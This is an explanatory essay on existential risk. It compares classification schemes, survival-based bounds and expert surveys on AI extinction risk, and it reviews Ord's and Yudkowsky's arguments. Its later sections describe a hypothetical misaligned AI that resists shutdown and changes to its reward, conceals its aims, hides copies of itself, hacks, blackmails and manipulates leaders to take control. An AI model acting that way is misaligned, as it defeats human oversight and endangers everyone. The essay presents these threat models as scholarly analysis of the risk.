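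The scheme also gives a formula for the probability of extinction, *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the probability that a risk gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. If these are 10%, 50% and 2%, *p* is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves *p*. But cutting *c* by one percentage point reduces *p* only to 0.0009, while cutting *e* by one point reduces it to 0.0005. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing proportional reductions in each probability rather than percentage-point reductions.

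With a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% because the damage is global almost immediately, so money is better spent on deflecting the asteroid beforehand and securing food for afterwards. In general, the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three layers.

The formula treats each risk separately and does not account for how one defence affects another. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also discuss conditions that weaken all three layers at once.

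### Risk factors

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the 1977 runway collision in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history, to illustrate how one disaster can make another more likely. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to Tenerife, which became so crowded that crews could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack damaged neither of the airliners that collided, but the crowding it caused removed a safeguard.

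A risk factor is something that makes existential catastrophes more likely without being one itself. Ord compares it to smoking, which is not a disease but contributes to many. His main example is war between great powers. Even if civilisation survived such a war, it could push governments to build more dangerous weapons and make them less willing to cooperate against other threats. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also include bad global governance and regional wars. Even a catastrophe that kills a billion people is a risk factor if it leaves the survivors less able to withstand the next one.

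Ord measures a risk factor by comparing the total existential risk as things stand with what it would be if the factor were as low as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the total is 10%, and that it would be 8% if everyone could be sure there would be no great-power war. Great-power war then accounts for 2 percentage points, which are already included in the 10%. If two governments at war rush out an unsafe AI system and it takes over, that counts both as an AI catastrophe and towards the contribution of war.

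This partly fixes a problem with sorting risks by origin. AI can be both an item on Ord's list and a risk factor for engineered pandemics, the next entry. But readers have to combine the list with the idea of risk factors, because the list alone presents AI and engineered pandemics as separate dangers.

### Three cases in every scheme

The table shows where each scheme places a supervolcanic eruption, an engineered pandemic and a takeover by misaligned AI. An asterisk marks a placement that the scheme's authors did not make themselves, or made only in part.

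| Scheme | Supervolcanic eruption | Engineered pandemic | Takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: Bostrom, 2002 | Left out as too unlikely; otherwise a bang or crunch* | Bang | Bang or shriek |
| Outcome: Bostrom, 2013 | Extinction or permanent stagnation* | Extinction or permanent stagnation* | Extinction or flawed realisation* |
| Origin: Ord | Natural | Future | Future |
| Mechanism: Avin and colleagues | Food supply fails; dust spreads on the wind; no food that grows without sunlight* | Bodies fail; virus spreads through travel; poor laboratory safety* | Technological systems fail; harm spreads through digital networks; weak oversight* |
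| Vulnerability and exposure: Liu and colleagues | Need for food, no warning system; living on Earth | Travel and close contact; synthetic biology, biological weapons | "Intended" vulnerability; AI developed for other purposes |
| Defence: Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Natural, large, habitat* | Malicious, cascading, vector | Unseen, leverage, agency |

The eruption and the pandemic could have the same outcome in Bostrom's 2013 scheme, yet almost nothing that prevents one would prevent the other. Ord puts the pandemic and the AI takeover in the same category, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give them different labels at every layer. They use "agency" to mean that an AI might deliberately seek out survivors and anticipate their plans, which the other schemes miss. They use "leverage" to mean that a small trigger causes enormous harm in one or a few steps, in this case through a sudden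 improvement in the AI's abilities.

The label "unseen" is more doubtful. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it for harm that the people taking the risk do not foresee, and they chose it in 2020 because they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. But developers who build such a system after reading detailed warnings about it would be closer to causing what the scheme calls an accident, which is harm that is foreseen but not intended. The label can therefore change as developers learn more, even if the danger stays the same.

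Liu and colleagues classify misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability, which is even stranger, because by definition nobody intends a misaligned AI to have its goals. They seem to mean that people create the technology intentionally. By that standard, the electricity grid would also be an intended vulnerability, but they classify it as active.

### Rank the hazards or study the system?

These schemes reflect a dispute about how to study catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord list separate hazards and compare them. Liu and colleagues, Avin and colleagues and many of the Cambridge authors think the connections between hazards and societies deserve more attention. Liu and colleagues say the first group's focus is too narrow, but they don't say it is mistaken.

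Their case rests partly on history. Civilisations have often collapsed slowly, from a mixture of causes, in ways that Liu and colleagues call "boring". Others seemed stable until a small shock brought them down. In the past, a collapse in one region usually left other regions standing, but trade and technology now connect most of the world. If this is right, a list of spectacular hazards will leave out some of the most likely routes to disaster, because no single event along the way looks big enough to include.

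They also worry about how politicians will use a list of risks. A government might pay for vaccine factories and technical research on AI safety, declare the problems solved, and never get round to slower and more expensive reforms. Preventing a nuclear war would be a historic achievement, but much less of one if ecosystems collapsed a few decades later. Sundaram and Mani find that institutions already tend to deal with one hazard or class of hazards at a time, and do less about the weaknesses that several hazards share.

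The case for ranking hazards starts with the difficulty of killing everyone. People live all over the planet, and some have years of stored food or go months without outside contact. Many hazards weaken a society without coming close to causing extinction, so someone who cares mainly about extinction has good reason to focus on the few that might reach everybody. The historical collapses that Liu and colleagues cite all left survivors, and people later built other civilisations. A long list of vulnerabilities also gives little idea of where to start.

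Both sides claim that the danger they care about is too dull to get attention. Bostrom warned in 2002 of a "good-story bias", which leads people to overrate disasters that would make good films. He thought people neglected sudden extinction with no warning and no heroes, while Liu and colleagues think they neglect slow decline. Both could be right that films ignore these scenarios, but that doesn't make the scenarios more probable.

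The disagreement depends largely on whether a collapsed world civilisation would recover. Bostrom worried that survivors would run short of fuel and ores, but he also thought that a good record of past technology would make rebuilding easier. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), as Sundaram and Mani describe their work, sketched how a collapse could lead to extinction much later. In their example, the world's oil resources are destroyed, institutions and food supplies fail, and the remaining people retreat into separate enclaves, where natural disasters eventually kill them. The scenario shows a possible path to extinction but not its likelihood. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the chance of permanent loss an open and important question. If recovery is very likely, slow collapse is mostly a global catastrophic risk, and ranking the few hazards that could kill everyone makes sense for preventing extinction.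 If recovery is unlikely, many of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues list are existential risks as well.

Sundaram and Mani describe a recent attempt to join the two approaches, a framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025). It keeps hazards and vulnerabilities but adds amplification, where one failure makes others worse, and latent risk, which becomes active only after the world has changed. For example, a disease that modern hospitals control easily could be a latent risk if it would spread unchecked after a nuclear war. Someone who ranks hazards by the harm they could do today would put that disease near the bottom.

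## How do they estimate the probabilities, and can the numbers be compared?

Ord's list of odds for the next hundred years includes 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. These are different kinds of estimate, because the first can be based on the record of past eruptions, while the second has to come from somebody's judgement.

### What can 200,000 years of survival rule out?

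If humans have the same chance *p* of dying out from natural causes every year, their chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so any value of *p* that would have made surviving that long almost impossible is probably too high.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall use this reasoning to put a ceiling on the natural risk. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 6 in 10 million. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 1 in 10. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these ceilings come to roughly 1 in 140 and 1 in 870. Because the method doesn't require a list of hazards, the ceilings also cover natural dangers that scientists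 have not discovered.

The "one in ten" is the chance that humans would have lasted this long if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high. The 1 in 87,000 is a ceiling, and the true risk could be far below it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get a ceiling ten times lower, 1 in 870,000 a year, by counting from the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago. That comes to 1 in 8,700 a century, close to Ord's 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. But this method counts the genus as having survived, even though species within it, such as *Homo erectus*, died out.

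The obvious objection is survivorship bias. A species that dies out early produces no researchers, so anyone who studies extinction will find that their own species has survived so far, whether it was safe or just lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a species that survived a very high risk by luck would usually have a short record. If species typically die out after 1,000 years and typically need a million years to develop science, the few that develop it will mostly have done so unusually fast, in about 1,000 years. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two.

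The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, however lucky the species. Everyone who can ask the question would then have a record that long, so its length would be no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timescale implausible because chance plays a part in nearly all biological and cultural change. They note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing could vary, though making art is a much earlier step than developing the science to date fossils. Their stronger evidence comes from other species, whose extinctions did not affect whether humans would exist to study them. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about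 1 in 560,000 a year for one species, well below both ceilings.

The argument works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Natural viruses can now spread by plane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The argument also covers only extinction, while Ord's figures include unrecoverable collapse. For most of those 200,000 years there was no civilisation to lose, so the record cannot show whether a large eruption would cause such a collapse today.

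### Chains of estimates for nuclear war and pandemics

The same formula sets only a weak upper limit on the chance of nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 1 in 35, the chance of such a long gap would be about one in ten, as it was for 200,000 years at 1 in 87,000. But an annual chance of 1 in 35 makes nuclear war in the next hundred years about 94% likely. The record is far too short to rule that out, and most nuclear wars would leave survivors anyway.

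Researchers therefore estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use one in three and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction through nuclear winter. The risk for 1962 is then 1/3 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 3,000, more than four times their 1 in 14,000 ceiling for natural risks. This result depends on one president's impression and an assumed extinction rate. If one nuclear war in 100,000 caused extinction, the risk would be 1 in 300,000, below even the lower ceiling of 1 in 87,000.

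A longer record helps with the early steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst counts five serious false alarms and confrontations in 80 years and thinks each had a 2% chance of leading to all-out nuclear war. That makes 0.125% a year, or about 12% a century. Climate models can then estimate how much smoke would block the sun, and crop models how far harvests would fall. Someone still has to guess how often the survivors would never recover. If the guess is one time in a hundred, the chance of a war with no recovery is about 1 in 850 a century. The count of incidents is the most reliable of these numbers, but it still depends on what qualifies as serious.

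Ord's figure for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he explained that he had not put it higher partly because there was no known scientific route from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. So the figure allows for something scientists have missed, as well as the few steps they can model.

Pandemic estimates work similarly. For natural pandemics, analysts can start from humanity's survival record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural diseases to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have made them at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times. For engineered pathogens, an analyst could start with the number of known laboratory escapes, then estimate how many laboratories do risky work, how often an escape would start a pandemic, and how often that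 pandemic would kill everyone. Ord thinks the record of escapes is much worse than people realise, but there is no record of a pandemic killing everyone.

The probability of a deliberate attack is harder still to estimate, because it depends on motives. If one person in ten million would release a catastrophic virus given the ability, the chance that at least one of 1,000 capable people would do so is about 0.01%. With a million capable people, it is nearly 10%. Ord worries that cheaper biotechnology, and now AI, will increase the number of capable people, but there are no reliable data on what share of them would release a virus.

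### Ord's list and the 2008 conference

Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In the 2024 talk he said which risks had risen or fallen but gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded most of the originals to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed by that much.

The table sets his list beside an informal poll. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. They do not say how many people answered. The table converts the participants' median estimates for human extinction into odds.

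| Risk | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Ord, 2024: direction | Oxford conference, 2008: extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | – | – |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | – | – |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | – | – |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Mixed (pandemics as a whole) | 1 in 2,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | 1 in 100 |
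| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | – |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – | – |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Mixed (pandemics as a whole) | 1 in 50 |
| Misaligned AI (2008: superintelligent AI) | 1 in 10 | Mixed | 1 in 20 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | – | – |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | – | – |
| Total | 1 in 6 | – | About 1 in 5 |

Ord lowered his estimate for climate change because the world's emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, from 1.5–4.5°C. He raised his estimate for nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the last big arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire and a major funder of peace work was gone. On pandemics, he weighed the very fast development of COVID-19 vaccines against weak spending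 on preparing for the next pandemic.

The totals are close, but the 2008 participants thought nuclear war was ten times as likely to cause extinction as Ord thought it was to cause existential catastrophe, although extinction is the narrower outcome. They also gave AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology the same 5% chance of causing extinction, while Ord has no separate entry for nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". For instance, they left out blank answers, although some people who left blanks may have meant zero.

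Their most useful question was about the size of the disaster. For the biggest natural pandemic, the median estimate was 60% for a million deaths, 5% for a billion and 0.05% for extinction. For superintelligent AI, the estimates were 10%, 5% and 5%. The participants apparently thought that an AI that killed a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone. Changing the question from a million deaths to extinction cuts the figure for a natural pandemic by a factor of 1,200 but the figure for AI only by half, so any comparison of the two risks depends on which question people answered.

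### Who gave the AI figures, and what were they asked?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It covered 1,580 researchers, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

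At least three other groups have given estimates to compare with theirs. In 2022, superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts in a long tournament, and most of the superforecasters were AI sceptics. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts answered questions that assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

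| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | 2100 | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 100 years | 10% (his own figure) |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%; AI experts 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
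| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | None | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | None | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| AI safety and existential risk leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no cause specified | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
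| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow; 10% if rapid |

Some of the differences come from who answered. People who run organisations devoted to existential risk have mostly already decided that the risk is serious, so 25% from them is unsurprising. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an even more self-selected group, the audience for a talk at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, about three times the researchers' mean.

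Even people answering the same question can interpret it differently. One person at the 2026 summit put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. The question also did not mention AI, so the 25% figure includes nuclear war and pandemics, though many respondents were probably thinking mostly of AI.

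The figure of 10% appears often in this literature but rarely refers to the same outcome over the same period. In the December 2024 survey, it is the probability of extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future. Ord's 10% is for the next hundred years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate for AI killing all humans within a decade. If that chance stayed the same every decade, the probability over a century would be about 65%. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

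NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes another 10% estimate, from a report by more than 270 experts. It is the probability that AI will cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. COVID-19 exceeded both thresholds and is not considered an existential catastrophe.

The choice of average also matters. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 15%, much like in the 2023 survey. Researchers disagree at least this widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the December 2024 survey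 gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

Opinion probably shifted less between the last two rounds than the median's jump from 5% to 10% suggests. The mean rose by only about 2 percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers and few write 7%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

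### Do the AI numbers mean anything?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down his invitation to the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions in which respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build machines better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, later regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

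Dietterich is right that one of the questions tells people to assume such machines, but the assumption does not seem to have inflated the answers. On that question, the median answer for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. The questions about extinction or disempowerment did not include the instruction, and the mean answers to them were between 14% and 19%.

A worse problem is that the answers are inconsistent. The chance of AI causing extinction because humans cannot control it can't be higher than the chance of AI causing extinction for any reason, yet researchers gave the narrower event a median of 10% and the broader one 5%. AI Impacts put the questions to different random groups, so no individual contradicted themselves, but with hundreds of people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The same pattern appeared in 2022. Mentioning a loss of control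 probably made the danger easier to picture, so a difference of a few percentage points between surveys with different wording means very little.

Grace defends the survey against a different worry, that people frightened of AI were more likely to answer it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she explains that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence against the idea that a few activists produced the result, but weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Including them might well have lowered the figure, since many researchers there consider talk of extinction a distraction,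 but nobody has tested this.

Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low. So newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity went further than the answers justify.

People may also be bad at using small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the tournament's organisers, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower if they were first shown examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. If AI researchers respond the same way, "5%" might just mean "unlikely". AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1%, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar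 or slightly higher figures. The reply is reasonable for researchers used to numbers, but it would be more convincing if somebody ran the same experiment on them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory, or personal judgement, and that only judgement is available for extinction by AI. A good forecasting record does not help much either, because you would need thousands of someone's forecasts about rare events to learn whether they can tell a 1 in 1,000 event from a 1 in 10,000 event, and nobody has those. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers.

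AI Impacts has two answers. The first is that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, however unreliable its percentages are. The second is that a government deciding whether to regulate AI is acting on some view of the future, even if it never writes down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both points, since they object to precise numbers and not to caution. Their argument is also a problem for AI sceptics, because if nobody can support a figure of 10%, it is hard to see how anybody could support one of 0.001%.

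The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the figures are too high as well as uncertain. In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, he compares well-known estimates with the evidence behind them. He criticises Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change because Ord looked for ways warming could destroy humanity's potential and found little support for any of them. Ord could reply that scientists might have missed something, and that 1 in 1,000 is a modest allowance for this. Ord lowered his estimate in 2024, though he did not say by how much.

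The disagreement is mostly about how much probability to add for what nobody understands. Climate scientists have studied warming for decades, so that addition should be small for climate change. Ord's highest estimates are for AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, which are the least understood. These may be the greatest dangers, or his estimates may be higher because less is known about them, and readers can't tell which from his list.

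### Does Ord's ranking survive a tenfold error?

If Ord's figure for AI is ten times too high and his others are right, the risk from AI is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10. AI would fall from first place to fourth, behind engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other risks from human activity. It would still be ten times as likely as nuclear war or climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, and a hundred times as likely as all the natural risks together. Treating the eleven risks as independent gives a total of about 18%, close to Ord's own 1 in 6. With the lower figure for AI, the total is about 10%.

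So AI's first place is uncertain. Within the factor of three that Ord allows, AI could be 1 in 30 and engineered pandemics 1 in 10. AI's lead over the natural risks is much more secure, since Ord would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand to erase it. That part of the ranking has the best evidence, because the survival argument limits how high the natural risks can be. If Thorstad were right and every figure were ten times too high, the order would stay the same, but the total would be about 1 in 50.

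The ranking of risks also depends on the outcome being forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 0.38% and extinction from nuclear war at about 0.07%. But for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, the same group put nuclear war at about 4% and AI at about 2%.

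## How do they treat AI beside nuclear, biological and natural threats?

Ord calls the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in *The Precipice*, yet he gives AI the highest probability. He thinks a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a robust case for a tiny one, such as an asteroid impact. That is reasonable, but it makes AI harder to compare with the other threats.

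The table compares the four threats roughly as the introductions present them. Natural pandemics are in the same column as engineered ones.

| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it does harm | Blast, fire and radiation, then smoke that blocks sunlight | Infection passes from person to person | Dust and other particles block sunlight | A capable system pursues its own goals and takes control from people |
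| Precedent | Two cities bombed in 1945; several near misses | Black Death, Spanish flu, COVID-19; laboratory escapes | Craters of past impacts; eruptions that humans survived | None; the nearest comparison is human power over other animals |
| Main evidence | Records of false alarms; climate models | Medical history; laboratory records | Geology; humanity's long survival | Reasoning about how AI systems learn; expert opinion; some experiments |
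| Path to extinction or collapse | Harvests fail for years and survivors never rebuild | A pathogen reaches everyone, or too few people remain to run a civilisation | Harvests fail for years and survivors never rebuild | People lose control for good, whether or not they die |
| Existing safeguards | Deterrence, treaties, warning systems | Vaccines, disease monitoring, a ban on biological weapons | Asteroid tracking; little against supervolcanoes | Human oversight, research on alignment, companies' own rules |

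### Where the doubt lies

Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons exist or that a large war would kill millions. People doubt that a terrible famine would keep the world from ever recovering, and they have the same doubt about a supervolcano. With AI, most of the doubt is over whether anyone will build a system with the necessary abilities and the wrong goals. Readers who grant that such a system exists, and that it far outclasses humans, will probably find the rest of the argument easy to believe. This may be why the participants in the 2008 Oxford conference thought superintelligent AI was as likely to kill everyone as to kill a billion people.

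Yudkowsky's (2006) draft for the 2008 volume contrasted AI with two other hazards in the book. Scientists can use statistics on asteroid strikes to estimate their small annual probabilities, and precise, well-confirmed physics to show that some particle-accelerator disasters are impossible or nearly so. Neither method works for AI. Yudkowsky thought this made an AI catastrophe more worrying, "not less". Nobody can show that the risk from AI is low in the way that the survival record does for natural extinction, but it might still be very small.

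Safeguards against AI also differ from those against the other threats. A misaligned AI could anticipate people's defences, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues meant by "agency". Ord thinks such an AI would also hide its intentions until people were too weak to stop it. He expects treaties on AI to be exceptionally difficult because countries' compliance would be even harder to check than it is for biological weapons.

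### Ord's argument, step by step

Ord's thirteen pages on AI, which the LessWrong post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, also reached magazine readers in a shorter form as Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). The argument has six steps:

1. Researchers may well build artificial general intelligence (AGI) this century, and it could surpass humans in almost every domain.
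2. Humans control their future because they are the most intelligent species, so building something more intelligent puts that control at risk.
3. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system human values.
4. A capable system with other goals would resist correction and seek power.
5. It could succeed.
6. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe, even if people survived.

Ord's argument that AGI could be built combines observation and judgement. He describes AlphaZero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess from scratch, going from novice to grandmaster level in four hours. The same algorithm then learned Go. An earlier program had mastered dozens of Atari video games using only the score and the pixels on the screen. But games have clear rules and a score, which most human work lacks. For the leap to AGI, Ord relies on a 2016 survey of more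 than 300 machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance that it would do so by 2025. Ord warns that the survey shows what experts find plausible, not when AGI will arrive.

**Intelligence and control.** Ord observes that humans choose their own futures, while chimpanzees and blackbirds do not. The inference to AI is weaker because it rests on a single case, in which the less intelligent species neither designed the more intelligent one nor could switch it off. Ord concedes that losing first place in intelligence might not be much cause for concern on its own, since people might hope to keep control in many ways. The argument therefore depends mainly on the next two steps.

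Ord discusses reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for some actions and learns to get more of it. Designers can write the reward rule themselves, for example by counting points in a game, or have the system infer one from human behaviour, as when a drone learns to avoid obstacles by watching an expert pilot. Ord thinks human values are too complex to write down, and that researchers were not close to inferring them from behaviour. People also disagree about values and change their minds. This part of Ord's argument describes the methods of 2020 accurately, but the prediction that they would still fail for AGI rests on reasoning.

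The step in Ord's argument where AI systems resist correction rests almost entirely on reasoning. Suppose a warehouse system gets one point for every box it packs, and packs 100 an hour. It will earn 1,000 points in ten hours, but only 100 if somebody turns it off after the first. If the system can find an easy way to prevent the shutdown, a plan that includes it will score higher than one that doesn't, even if the system feels no fear and doesn't value its own life. By the same logic, it would resist changes to its reward, acquire more resources and conceal what it was doing. The logic is sound for a system that chooses whichever plan it expects to bring the most reward. However, Ord gives no example of a system that had done so in earnest, and whether training produces such systems is an empirical question.

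Ord begins his account of how an AI could take control with things that criminals have already done over the internet, such as taking over insecure computers, stealing money and blackmailing people. An AI could also hide thousands of copies of itself. By then it would be as powerful as a criminal underworld, and harder to eliminate. To overcome everyone else, it would still have to become much more powerful, perhaps by designing weapons, improving its own intelligence or manipulating world leaders. Ord admits that this part is more speculative. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each got control of large parts of the world by persuading others to fight for them, so an AI wouldn't need robots. Unlike them, an AI with backup copies might not die.

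The last step, losing control for good, is existential partly by definition, since Ord applies that term to any permanent loss of humanity's potential. He says the outcome might even be decent if the small number of people who set up the system happened to do it well.

The Nautilus version is less cautious than the book. It keeps Ord's statement that the case for AI risk is speculative, but leaves out the next sentence, where he calls it the most speculative case for a major risk in the book. It also leaves out his remark that AI's final rise to power is more speculative than the earlier stages, and his discussion of how people might survive a takeover. These passages might have reassured a doubtful reader.

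### Yudkowsky's warnings about how people think

Yudkowsky titled his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* because AI might solve other existential risks. He thought people who underestimate AI's power would overlook its benefits as well as its dangers. Ord similarly says the risk is a reason to proceed with caution, not to abandon AI.

Unlike Ord, Yudkowsky spends much of his chapter on the mistakes people make when they think about AI. One is to imagine that an AI would be like a person. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a supercomputer that could observe the whole Earth at once. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still tended to treat Uncomp as a being with humanlike limits. Another mistake is to think of intelligence as the difference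 between Einstein and an ordinary person. Yudkowsky thinks the relevant comparison is between humans and mice. On that comparison, "intelligence is no match for a gun" sounds much less sensible, because intelligence produced the gun.

Yudkowsky also describes what he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, because the superintelligence might not want to bake them. He thinks it is just as mistaken to argue that AI will wipe out humanity because it could as to argue that it will cure diseases because it could. He also distrusts any claim about what "AIs" in general would want, because he thinks two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

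This is a useful test of Ord's argument, which avoids the fallacy by offering a motive. Ord says that a system that maximises reward will seek power as a means to that end. But the argument applies only to systems that work in roughly this way, not to everything people call AI.

In Yudkowsky's account, things start to go wrong with a well-meaning mistake. He tells a story, which he warns may be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It worked on photographs it had never seen but failed when the army tested it, because all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. He worries that a far more powerful system could have the same kind of flaw. It might learn to value smiling human faces while it was weak and could get them only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful, it might discover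 that it could fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles instead.

The speed of the change matters a great deal in this scenario because the builders might have no time to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky compares AI with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. If each nuclear reaction triggers 0.9994 others on average, the process dies out, and only about 0.25% of the activity remains after 10,000 rounds. If each triggers 1.0006, the activity grows about 400-fold in the same number of rounds. An AI that could improve itself might cross a similar threshold, with each improvement leading to more than one other on average. The analogy shows how steady work can produce a sudden result, but it is not evidence that AI has such a threshold.

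### How the 2023 volume revises the argument

Burden and colleagues trace these ideas back to Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". They recall that Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed two of the idea's best-known proponents, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, on or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. They find his scepticism reasonable, since nobody then had the theory or observations to support such large claims. Twenty years later, Rees was an editor of the volume in which they wrote this, and almost a third of it was about AI.

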